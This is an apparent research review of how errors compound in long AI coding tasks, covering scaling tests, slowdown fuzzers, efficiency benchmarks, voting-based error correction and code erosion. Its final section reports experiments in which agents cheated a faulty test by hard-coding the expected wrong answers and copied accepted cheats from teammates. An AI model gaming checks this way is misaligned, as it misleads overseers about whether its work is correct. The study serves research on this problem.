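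A decisive test needs to give agents a short and a long version of each task that begin the same way, run each version several times, and score both at the point where the short version ends. The short version might ask an agent to add three features to a program, and the long version might ask for the same three and then three more. The evaluator would save a copy of the program when the third feature was finished, so that later work could not repair or damage what was scored.

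Such a test doesn't need to be very large if the effect is as strong as in Zhao's experiments. Zhao randomly split the 100 problems 200 times, each time using half at the short length and half at the long one. The drop was detectable in all 200 splits for one experiment and in 76% of them for another. Running the same problems at both lengths is even more sensitive.

If agents did equally well on the first three features in both versions, the result would support the prefix assumption, and the repeated runs in METR's data would then be evidence that risk rises during a task. If they did worse in the long version, part of what looks like growing risk would be present from the start. An evaluator could measure that part by giving the agent the full assignment and stopping it after the third feature.

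## Can a program that scales badly be recognised from small inputs?

Long agent tasks are slow to run and hard to score, so there is little data on how risk changes within them. A program's running time is much easier to study, because a tester can run the same program on inputs of a dozen sizes in a few minutes. If the tester can find the program's growth rate from those runs, they can work out how long it will take on untested inputs.

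### The doubling test

The simplest method is to time a program on an input of size n and again on one of size 2n, then divide the second time by the first. If the running time is proportional to n^b, the ratio is 2^b. A ratio near 2 therefore suggests linear growth, near 4 quadratic, and near 8 cubic. The exponent b is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, so a ratio of 2.8 means that b is about 1.5.

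Real programs usually mix work that grows at different rates. Suppose a program spends one microsecond on each of n items and then makes n^2 comparisons at a nanosecond each, so it takes n + 0.001n^2 microseconds in total.

| n | Time at n | Time at 2n | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 ms | 0.11 ms | 2.1 |
| 500 | 0.75 ms | 2 ms | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 2 ms | 6 ms | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 110 ms | 420 ms | 3.8 |
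| 100,000 | 10.1 s | 40.2 s | 4.0 |

At n = 50, the comparisons take less than 5% of the time and raise the ratio only from 2 to 2.1, a change that ordinary variation between runs can easily hide. A sound program with n log n growth would look worse, with a ratio of about 2.35 at the same sizes. The two kinds of work take equal time at n = 1,000, and the ratio gets close to 4 only when n is much larger.

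In the first row, doubling the number of items multiplies the time by 2.1. At that rate, a million items would take about 2 seconds, but this program takes 17 minutes. A forecast from the row for 10,000 items is about 13 minutes, which is close enough for most purposes.

Sedgewick and Wayne's *DoublingRatio.java* runs the doubling test on code that examines every set of three numbers in a list. The code's running time grows cubically, so each doubling of the list should multiply it by 8. In the sample run included with the program, that ratio is 2.7 at 250 numbers, 4.8 at 500 and 6.9 at 1,000, and it settles at 8.0 only from 4,000. A tester who stopped at 250 would have guessed that the growth was between linear and quadratic.

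Timing a program at several input sizes reveals the problem earlier. In the invented program, the time per item is 1.05 microseconds at n = 50, 1.10 at 100, 1.20 at 200 and 1.40 at 400. In a linear program, the time per item would stay level. A straight line through these four points, with a slope of 0.001, gives the right forecast for a million items from inputs of 400 or fewer. But this requires timings accurate to a few per cent and the right formula. A single power of n fitted to the same four timings, with an exponent of 1.14, forecasts only 4 seconds for the million items.

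### Counting operations

A tester who counts operations doesn't need accurate timings. The invented program makes 2,500 comparisons at n = 50 and 10,000 at n = 100, so the count grows by a factor of exactly 4, while the measured running time grows by a factor of 2.1. The count is also the same on every run if the program makes no random choices.

*Empirical Computational Complexity*, an early draft of a 2007 paper by Goldsmith, Aiken and Wilkerson, describes Trend Profiler, a tool for recognising bad scaling in whole programs from small inputs. It runs a program on inputs whose sizes differ by factors of a thousand or more and counts how often each basic block (a stretch of code with no branches) runs. It fits a straight line and a power law, a × n^b, to each block's counts, where n is the input size. The programmer can sort the blocks by exponent, or by how often each is predicted to run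 on an input larger than any in the test.

Selection sort, a simple sorting method, illustrates this. It makes exactly n(n − 1)/2 comparisons to sort n numbers. From lists of 8 to 4,096 numbers, the tool estimated 0.45 × n^2.02. This is slightly off because the true formula includes a smaller term, −n/2, which matters most for short lists. From lists of 256 to 128,000 numbers, the tool estimated n^2/2.

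They also found a real fault in the code that reads input for Banshee, a program for analysing C code. One function found the last entry in a list by walking through the whole list from the start. In runs on 31 C programs, the function ran about 0.076 × n^1.24 times, where n is the size of the C program, and the loop inside it ran about 0.028 × n^1.71 times. Dividing the second formula by the first shows that the lists grew too, from about 10 entries when n is 1,000 to about 240 when n is a million. An ordinary profiler, which reports where one run spends its time, wouldn't have ranked the line in this loop highly on small or medium inputs, but the fitted formulas predicted that it would run more often than any other line when n is 10 million. Storing the position of the last entry would remove the need for the loop.

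*Measuring Empirical Computational Complexity*, a later Berkeley dissertation, describes an improved version that chooses from a wider range of formulas. This version diagnosed several artificial but realistic scaling faults without any run that needed a very large amount of computation. Faults of this kind can therefore often be recognised from small inputs. Counts leave out time that a program spends waiting, for example for a disk, so they can supplement timing but not fully replace it.

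### When only unusual inputs are slow

All these methods assume that the test inputs trigger the fault. Some programs are fast on nearly every input of any size and extremely slow on a few. Some regular expressions, which are patterns that programs use to search text or check input such as email addresses, behave this way.

In a regular expression, a plus sign means "one or more of the preceding item", so the pattern (b+)+c matches one or more groups of one or more b's, followed by a c. Given "bbbc", a typical matcher takes the three b's as a single group, finds the c and stops.

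When a simple matcher applies the pattern (b+)+c to "bbbd", it finds no c, so it goes back and tries grouping the b's differently. Three b's can be grouped in four ways: (bbb), (bb)(b), (b)(bb) and (b)(b)(b). With n b's there are 2^(n−1) ways, and the matcher has to try them all before it can reject the text. That is about 540 million for 30 b's and 550 billion for 40. The pattern b+c matches exactly the same text but allows only one way to group the b's.

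A doubling test on text that matches the pattern would show linear growth, even with a million b's. About 30 characters are enough to trigger the fault, but they have to be the right ones. Random sampling would hardly ever produce them, and property testing is designed to overlook faults that affect so few inputs.

### Searching for slow inputs

Fuzzing tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Most fuzzers look for crashes, and they keep an input to modify further if it reaches code that earlier inputs had not. *SlowFuzz* (Petsios et al., 2017) instead keeps the inputs that make the program execute the most instructions. The method requires no knowledge of how the program works. It changes an input at random, for example by altering, adding or reordering bytes, and saves the new version if the program runs more slowly on it than on earlier ones. It then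 repeats the process from the saved inputs.

SlowFuzz's worked example is quicksort, which picks one number from a list, divides the rest into smaller and larger numbers, and sorts each group in the same way. If it always picks the first number, a list that is already in order is the worst case, because one of the two groups is always empty. On the list 8, 5, 3, 7, 9, the program executes 37 lines of code. Changing the 8 to a 1 raises that to 52, so SlowFuzz keeps the change. Further changes of this kind lead to a fully sorted list, for which the number of lines executed grows with the square of the list's length.

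SlowFuzz's results on real software were uneven. It found inputs on which Apple's and OpenBSD's versions of quicksort ran more than three times slower than on their fastest inputs, but NetBSD's version ran only 9% slower. It did best on bzip2, a file compression program. Every compressed file it generated in the first hour took about 0.0006 seconds to unpack. It then found files that took around 0.2 seconds, about 300 times as long, although no file was larger than 250 bytes.

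SlowFuzz also discovered the pattern (b+)+c. In 100 sessions, it wrote regular expressions of up to ten characters, of which 6,201 were valid and caused some slowdown. An analysis tool classed 765 of these as worse than quadratic and another 78 as exponential. When SlowFuzz instead wrote text to match against 25 fixed patterns from software that protects websites, the slowdowns were only 8% to 25%. Those patterns may have been sound, or the search may not have been good enough, and the experiment doesn't show which.

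A search that accepts only slower inputs can get stuck, as Lemieux, Padhye and colleagues (2018) show in *PerfFuzz*. One example is a small program that counts how often each word occurs in a text. It keeps the words in 1,001 lists and uses a word's letters to compute which list it belongs to. If many different words belong to the same list, the program reads through that list again and again, and its running time becomes quadratic.

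The search starts from "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", in which every distinct word has its own list. Replacing the space between "brown" and "fox" with an underscore produces a word that shares a list with "dog", which is the first step towards the worst case. SlowFuzz would discard this text because it has one word fewer, so the program does less work in total. PerfFuzz tracks the most times any single input has run each branch in the code, and saves any input that exceeds one of these counts. It saves this text because the branch that moves along a shared list has run for the first time.

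In hour-long searches with inputs of up to 60 bytes, PerfFuzz nearly always found inputs that contained a few different words from one list, then as many repeats of the word at the far end of that list as would fit. On a pattern for checking web addresses, it found inputs with quadratic growth, such as long repetitions of "ftp://", while SlowFuzz found growth only slightly faster than linear. In six-hour runs on four widely used C libraries, the busiest branch ran 5 to 69 times as often on PerfFuzz's inputs as on SlowFuzz's.

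These searches find individual slow inputs, but a doubling test needs slow inputs of several sizes. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2018) search for a short starting input and a rule for lengthening it, which together can supply them. For (b+)+c, the starting input could be one b, and the rule could be to add another b each time. Going from 10 b's to 20 then multiplies the work by about a thousand, whereas linear growth would only double it.

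### How benchmarks test the speed of AI-written code

The first benchmarks for the efficiency of AI-written code mostly added timing to existing programming exercises. They differ in where their inputs come from and what they measure:

| Benchmark | Inputs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| ENAMEL (2024) | Generators written by experts | Time, compared with an expert's solution |
| COFFE (2025) | Automatically generated stress tests | Processor instructions |
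| BigO(Bench) (2025) | The same code run at increasing sizes | Estimated growth rate |
| EffiBench-X (2025) | Programming contest problems in six languages | Efficiency, compared with human experts' solutions |

Qiu, Tong and colleagues selected 142 problems for ENAMEL in *How Efficient is LLM-Generated Code?* (2024) and found that no model wrote code as efficient as an expert's. Like SlowFuzz, *COFFE* (2025) counts instructions because the count varies much less between runs than the time does. BigO(Bench) is the closest to a doubling test, because it prompts models for code with a particular growth rate and then estimates the rate they achieved. In *EffiBench-X* (2025), Qing, Zhu and colleagues extended the comparison beyond Python. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, the models fell further behind human experts in Java, C++ and Go than in Python, Ruby and JavaScript.

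Many of these early comparisons may have measured very little. Some benchmarks supply both a standard solution and a faster one for each problem, to show that improvement is possible. In July 2026, *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* reported running both solutions to 1,538 tasks from four benchmarks, 30 times each. The supposedly faster solution was measurably faster for only 94 tasks (6%).

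The researchers then read 308 of the remaining pairs. In 99 of them the two solutions did not differ meaningfully, and 15 of those were identical. In the other 209, the faster solution had a better algorithm or data structure that should have saved time, but the test inputs were too small to show it. One task is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard solution tries every set of three and the faster one works through pairs, but the longest list in the tests has six numbers. Six numbers form 20 sets of three and 15 pairs, while a thousand numbers form 166 million sets of three and half a million pairs.

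That example comes from ENAMEL but may misrepresent it. The re-test lists 164 ENAMEL tasks, which is the number in HumanEval, the benchmark ENAMEL drew on. Qiu and colleagues kept only 142 of those tasks and wrote new input generators for them. The re-test may therefore have used HumanEval's small inputs instead of ENAMEL's own.

When the researchers had language models write harder tests for 1,345 of the tasks that had shown no difference in speed, the more efficient solution ran measurably faster in about a quarter of them.

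### Larger and more awkward inputs

Newer benchmarks try to construct worst-case inputs directly. *TRACE* (2026) tests code that AI systems have translated from one programming language to another. It has GPT-4o write programs that generate large inputs meant to make the translated code run slowly. The prompt includes the best generators so far and how the code ran on their inputs, so each round builds on the last, much as in fuzzing.

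*STAB* (Lim, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) generates inputs from the description of a problem, without needing a solution to it. It first finds the largest input the rules allow. This can take care, because a problem may allow up to 100,000 rows and 100,000 columns but no more than a million cells in total. It then searches a catalogue covering 13 families of algorithms for arrangements known to cause trouble, such as a sorted list for a naive quicksort or a tree that is one long chain. Finally, a language model writes a program that generates an input with that size and arrangement.

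The researchers tested STAB on 270 contest problems, using five human solutions per problem in each of three languages. A generated test succeeded if a solution took longer on it than on any of the contest's own tests. Averaged over four language models, 73% of STAB's tests succeeded, compared with 54% when they simply asked the same models for slow inputs.

The next table gives the success rates on Python solutions for two of the models. EvalPerf and WEDGE are earlier methods that need a working solution. EvalPerf enlarges an input until the solution becomes slow. WEDGE works out conditions under which the solution should be slow, then uses a fuzzer to find inputs that meet them.

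| Method | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 nano |
|---|---|---|
| EvalPerf | 29% | 45% |
| WEDGE | 36% | 29% |
| STAB with neither component | 51% | 65% |
| STAB with the catalogue only | 70% | 64% |
| STAB with the largest sizes only | 72% | 66% |
| Full STAB | 74% | 71% |

Lim and colleagues consider the awkward arrangements essential, but their figures support this only modestly. Adding the catalogue to the largest sizes raised the success rate by one point for Gemini and four for GPT-5.4 nano. This is probably partly because they count a test as a success even if it is only slightly slower than the previous slowest, so a very large input can succeed against a program that scales well.

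Better evidence comes from comparing the fastest and slowest human solutions to each problem. With the contest's own tests, the two C++ solutions finished so quickly on 54% of problems that they were hard to tell apart. With STAB's tests, that happened on only 16%.

A program can also need more memory to run faster. For example, it can find repeated names quickly by storing every name it has seen, or it can use less memory and take longer. *BEST*, which Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers both speed and memory. It has 440 tasks, each divided into subtasks with different limits on time and memory, and experts wrote reference solutions that balance the two in different ways. The 50 models tested often struggled to write efficient code, particularly when they had to save memory.

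### How often correct code fails on large inputs

The STAB results can't answer this question for AI-written code, since they come from human solutions and count any new slowest time. *COMPASS* (Meaden, Jarosz and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to answering it. The study gave three models 50 problems from programming contests run by Codility, a company that tests programmers, and collected 64 Python solutions to each. One set of tests checked that the answers were correct, including in odd cases. Another used inputs near the largest size allowed, with strict time limits based on expert solutions.

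| Model | Correctness tests passed | Large-input tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 72% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 85% |
| o4-mini-high | 96% | 93% |

A solution that gives wrong answers will usually fail the large tests too, so the gap between the columns is a better guide to slowness than the second column alone. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests, very roughly, that otherwise correct code from Claude Opus 4 failed on large inputs half the time, compared with 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3% for o4-mini-high.

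The three models differ so much that no single failure rate would be meaningful. Ranking them by correctness would give the right order but badly understate how far Claude Opus 4 was behind. All three are from 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The problems date from 2011 to 2021 and were public, so the models may have seen good solutions in training. The time limits and the need for efficiency are obvious in a contest problem, whereas people who ask for a new database feature seldom mention either.

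### What measurements can't settle

No method can work out the growth rate of every program. For any program P, we can write a second program, Q, that runs P for n steps when given an input of size n. If P has finished by then, Q runs for another n^2 steps, and otherwise it stops at once. Q's growth is therefore quadratic if P eventually finishes and linear if it never does. A method that could always work out Q's growth rate could also be used to work out whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that.

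Q also shows that small inputs can be misleading. If P finishes after a billion steps, Q looks linear at every input size below a billion. Q is an artificial example, but ordinary software also changes its behaviour at certain sizes, for example when its data no longer fits in memory or when a database switches to a different method of running a query.

A fit therefore holds only in the range that the tester measured. McGeoch, Sanders and colleagues, in *Searching for Big-Oh in the Data*, point out that for any finite set of sizes, some rapidly growing function looks constant at all of them. For example,

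5 + (n − 10)^2 × (n − 20)^2 × (n − 40)^2

equals 5 when n is 10, 20 or 40, and about 28 billion when n is 80. Such functions are rare in practice. When McGeoch and colleagues tried several rules for estimating growth from data with little noise, the results were usually right to within a factor of about √n. That is accurate enough to tell n from n^2, but too coarse to tell n from n log n.

They also recommend testing a definite claim, such as "this program never makes more than 3n log₂ n comparisons", which a single counterexample can refute. No experiment can refute the claim that a program is O(n log n), because the growth could always slow down at sizes larger than those tested.

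Extrapolation can still work well within limits. Trend Profiler fitted a power law to the comparisons that a standard sorting function made on lists of up to 64,000 numbers. For a list of 4 million, about 60 times longer than any in the fit, the power law predicted 68 million comparisons and the function made 43 million. The forecast was within a factor of two even though the true growth was close to n log n, which no power of n matches exactly.

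The fitted rate depends on the inputs as well as the program. When the same researchers ran the GCC compiler on 253 files, one block's count seemed to grow almost as n^5. The block handled an unusual arrangement of classes in C++ code, which appeared far more often in the larger files in the collection. The fitted rate also depends on how size is measured. In another test, they measured a list of numbers by its file size, and selection sort appeared to grow as n^1.78 instead of n^2, because the longer lists contained larger numbers, which take up more characters.

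Knowing a program's growth rate doesn't show whether a better one was possible. Printing every pair of names in a list of n names has to take time proportional to n^2, but checking the list for duplicates can be done faster. To call quadratic growth a defect, an evaluator needs a reference solution that does better, or a proof that one exists. The comparison is unreliable if the reference solutions are poor. In EffiBench, one of the four benchmarks in the July 2026 re-test, GPT-3.5 Turbo had written the solutions that were supposed to be faster.

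## Are errors repaired, built upon or copied as work continues?

Under the formula p^n, a job fails at the first wrong step. But an AI system may notice and correct its mistake, or it may build the rest of a program on it. When several agents share a project, one agent's mistake can also appear in the others' work. Two systems with the same step accuracy can therefore perform very differently on a long task, and a test of single steps won't show the difference.

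### A million steps without an error

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player must move a stack of different-sized disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^D − 1 moves with D disks, or 1,048,575 moves with 20. In 2025, leading reasoning models that had to produce the whole solution themselves usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) but failed with more.

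*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, MAKER, that solved the 20-disk puzzle without a wrong move. MAKER uses GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before it answers, and calls it separately for every move. Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move, but none of the earlier history. The model returns the next move and the new positions.

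Because nothing accumulates in the prompt, a late step is no harder than the same step on its own. The error rate per step stayed about the same as the researchers added disks, whereas in Sinha and colleagues' running sums, step accuracy fell as the run went on. Splitting the task this way also makes extrapolation much safer. The researchers measured the error rate on a random sample of steps and used it to predict the success and cost of the full run before paying for it.

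Splitting the task isn't enough, because even a small error rate per step means that a task of a million steps will almost certainly fail. MAKER therefore prompts the model for the same move several times and accepts an answer only when it has k more votes than any other.

To find how often the right answer wins, assume that the votes are independent, that each is right with probability p, and that all the wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence of the same length that ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead. The first sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. Every winning sequence has one such partner, so the right answer is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely to win as the wrong one. One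 of them must win, which gives

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

When the step accuracy p is 0.99, (1 − p)/p is 1/99, so each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong step about 99 times rarer.

| Required lead, k | Average votes per step | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 | 1 in 100 | about 10^−4577 |
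| 2 | 2.04 | 1 in 9,800 | less than 10^−46 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 4.08 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

A lead of five votes would give the same 99% for nearly 100 million steps. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task 100 times as long needs about one more vote per step.

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was on the order of one in a thousand. At exactly that rate, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run with a lead of three and a 35% chance with a lead of two.

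The system has to vote after every step, or nearly every step. If it voted on batches of several steps instead, most batches would contain an error and few would match. At a step accuracy of 0.99, batches of 100 steps would make the work about 2.7 times as expensive, and batches of 1,000 about 23,000 times.

### Shared mistakes and tasks that don't split

The formula fails if the model makes the same mistake every time it sees a particular prompt. Step 10,241 of the Hanoi run took 18 votes, far more than any other step. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the third peg's list began with 14 and ended with 2, so disk 2 was on top. In the wrong answers, the model mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. The right move still won, and its lead grew when the researchers drew extra votes to check.

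Suppose the model had made that mistake 60% of the time. If voting stopped once one answer led by three votes, the right move would have won 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of four would have lowered that to 16%, because extra votes favor whichever answer the model gives more often. A single step like this among a million would probably ruin the run, but a random sample of 10,000 steps would include it only about 1% of the time. Even then, it would hardly change the average error rate.

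MAKER reduces shared mistakes by discarding any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, then asking again. Answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model had misread the position and was reasoning in circles. These answers were rare, so discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it greatly reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced one or two such steps at most, and without the filter there were many more. Meyerson and colleagues also suggest rewording the prompt between votes, so that a wording that happens to cause errors affects only some of them.

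A harder limit is that someone has to know the steps. The strategy in MAKER's prompt reduces every move to a simple rule. The model moves the smallest disk to the next peg if the previous move didn't involve that disk, and otherwise makes the only legal move that leaves it in place. The researchers supplied the strategy to test whether models can carry out a plan, and left planning to later work. In a first attempt at a more general system, agents split problems themselves, voting on how to do it. The system solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones, but multiplication is unusually easy to divide into parts.

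Someone who wants a database can't write down a million small steps in advance. Two good designs rarely match word for word, so a system that votes among attempts would need another way to decide which ones agree. Worse, the model may consistently prefer a poor design. If most attempts at a query planner read the whole table to find one row, voting will reliably select a planner with that flaw.

### Agents that extend their own programs

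Many programming steps have more than one acceptable answer, and some answers make later steps harder. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope with the consequences of their own choices. It has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints, with three to eight in each problem. At every checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and has to extend the program it wrote for the previous one.

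In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for fixed text or regular expressions. It then has to add support for JavaScript and C++, searches based on code structure, automatic corrections, and finally support for Go, Rust and Java. An agent that built its first version around Python will have to rewrite much of it. The specification covers only the program's outward behaviour, so the agent chooses the design. It never sees the tests, and it keeps only its code from one checkpoint to the next.

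The benchmark has three main scores. Under the strict score, a checkpoint counts as solved if the program passes all the tests for that checkpoint and for earlier ones. The isolated score leaves out the earlier tests. The core score uses only tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows explicitly.

GPT-5.5 had the best strict score in the paper, 14.8% (29 of the 196 checkpoints). No agent solved every checkpoint of any problem. Newer models have done little better. In November 2026, the best strict score on the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page was GPT-6 Astra's 16.3%, three checkpoints more than GPT-5.5. The leaderboard did not yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The last two columns of the table give the benchmark's measures of code quality, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

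| Model and effort setting | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
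| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The strict scores make the programs look worse than they are. A program that misses one edge case fails that checkpoint and every later one until the agent repairs the error. Opus 5.5 got the explicitly described behaviour right at nearly three quarters of the checkpoints.

Scores fell as the programs grew. Across the agents in the paper, the core score dropped from 64.6% at the first checkpoint of a problem to 35.5% at the last. The isolated score fell faster, from about 26% to 7%, as calculated from its ratio to the core score. Neither score includes the earlier tests, so old failures don't count against an agent twice. But the later features may be harder to build, as searching by code structure is harder than searching for fixed text. An agent that crashed also got zero for the rest of the problem, which would lower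 the later scores. The benchmark has no runs in which an agent adds the last feature to a sound program by someone else, so its results don't separate the effect of harder features from that of worse existing code.

### Erosion and verbosity

Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex. The calculation starts from cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of decision points in a function plus one. Each function then gets a mass:

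mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines, which gives a mass of 120, and eight small functions with a mass of 15 each. The program's erosion is 120/240, or 50%. A new feature needs ten more decisions. If the agent adds them to the large function, along with 44 lines, that function's mass rises to 22 × √144 = 264 and erosion rises to 69%. If the agent instead writes two new functions of 25 lines with five decisions each, erosion falls to 40%.

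Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. On a problem about allocating computer hardware, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. By the eighth and last checkpoint, the function had 240 lines, and the agent had replaced the standard tool with its own loop, which handled seven options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches.

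Orlanski and colleagues made the same measurements on 473 Python projects written mostly by people. Erosion averaged 0.34 in these projects and 0.68 in the agents' programs, while verbosity averaged 0.19 in the projects and 0.44 in the agents' programs. The verbosity comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because many of the patterns it uses were based on habits seen in AI-written code. High verbosity also isn't always a defect. Hugging Face's widely used transformers library scores 0.45 because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. GPT-6 Astra's later verbosity score of 0.16 is below the human average, but its erosion is still well above the human average.

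The agents' programs also got worse faster. Erosion grew by 0.026 per checkpoint, about five times the typical growth between the commits (saved versions) that the researchers sampled from each human project. But these steps aren't equivalent, because a checkpoint adds a set of features to a small new program, while two sampled commits may be a few days or several years apart.

Better instructions produced cleaner code but not more correct programs. One prompt told the agent to avoid a list of bad habits, including very large functions and needless checks. It cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but the model's strict score fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across GPT-5.5 and two earlier OpenAI models, the strict score fell by 2.4 points on average. MiniMax M2.7, a much weaker model, solved one more checkpoint with the prompt than without it. Erosion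 and verbosity started lower with the prompt but usually still rose from one checkpoint to the next, and only GPT-5.4's code got better over the course of a problem.

Agents with cleaner code did hardly any better at later checkpoints, though they should have if erosion caused failures. The correlation between a program's erosion and the pass rate at the next checkpoint was −0.02, compared with −0.21 for its number of lines. The number of lines was also more strongly correlated with the cost of the next checkpoint (0.50) than erosion was (0.17). Opus 5.5 fits this pattern, since at the highest effort setting it wrote much less eroded code but solved slightly fewer checkpoints.

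Agents build on their own poor choices, and their programs become more tangled, but the benchmark doesn't show that this tangling causes their failures. Eight checkpoints may be too few for a bad design to do much harm.

### Twice the output, no more reverts

A company's records can cover a much longer stretch of work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers the goal of doubling, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed set of changes, and merging it makes the changes part of the program. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

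Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. The pull requests also got larger. He and colleagues estimate that individual developers' use of AI multiplied their output by about 1.5, but can't say how much of the remaining increase AI caused.

Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Their share should have risen if the new code had often broken things. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and it comes from real work at a larger scale than any benchmark.

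Reverts are weaker evidence about compounding failures, because someone has to notice a defect before reverting it. A database query that reads a whole table goes unnoticed while the table is small. By the time the query becomes slow, other code may depend on the change that introduced it, making it easier to write a fix than to revert the change. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold at the company, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests in the same analysis. Without the records of reported bugs, the researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old defects or new AI-written ones.

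Rapid growth also lowers the share of reverts, because they come later than the changes they undo. Suppose developers revert 2% of each month's pull requests three months later, while output grows by 10% a month. Reverts will then make up only 1.5% of the current month's pull requests, although the code is no better. He et al. note this problem and warn that reverts don't capture incidents or poor maintainability.

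Meanwhile, people were checking less of the code. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. In a separate set of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that reviewers' comments per thousand lines have fallen by about half since early 2024. The share of non-AI pull requests that got a human review stayed near 80%, so counting reviews would not have revealed the decline.

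One result from the company suggests that existing code affects what AI can do. Developers who adopted AI produced 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Accumulated complexity may explain the difference, but the older repositories also use older technology, which could explain it too.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

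Agents increasingly work in groups and read each other's code, so a defect can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with reward hacking, an easily recognised defect in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The 17 experiments used about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once per round of work, and most of them ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

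Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for specific test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed the test, or report that the test was faulty. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

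Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared file, which showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled the code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

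In the first round, 33% of team members cheated even though the file was still empty and nobody had planted a cheat. They did so because of one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given the same sentence, 30 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team members cheated when the sentence was left out.

Rejecting a cheat only partly prevented later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file also cheated. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Agents evidently treat acceptance partly as permission, but even a rejected cheat shows them how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass.

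Warnings from honest agents worked much better when they came early. When a cheat in the file had no label, a warning in the team chat cut the share of agents who cheated to 20%. When the file already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

To test how far a cheat could spread, Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, the share reached 12%. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

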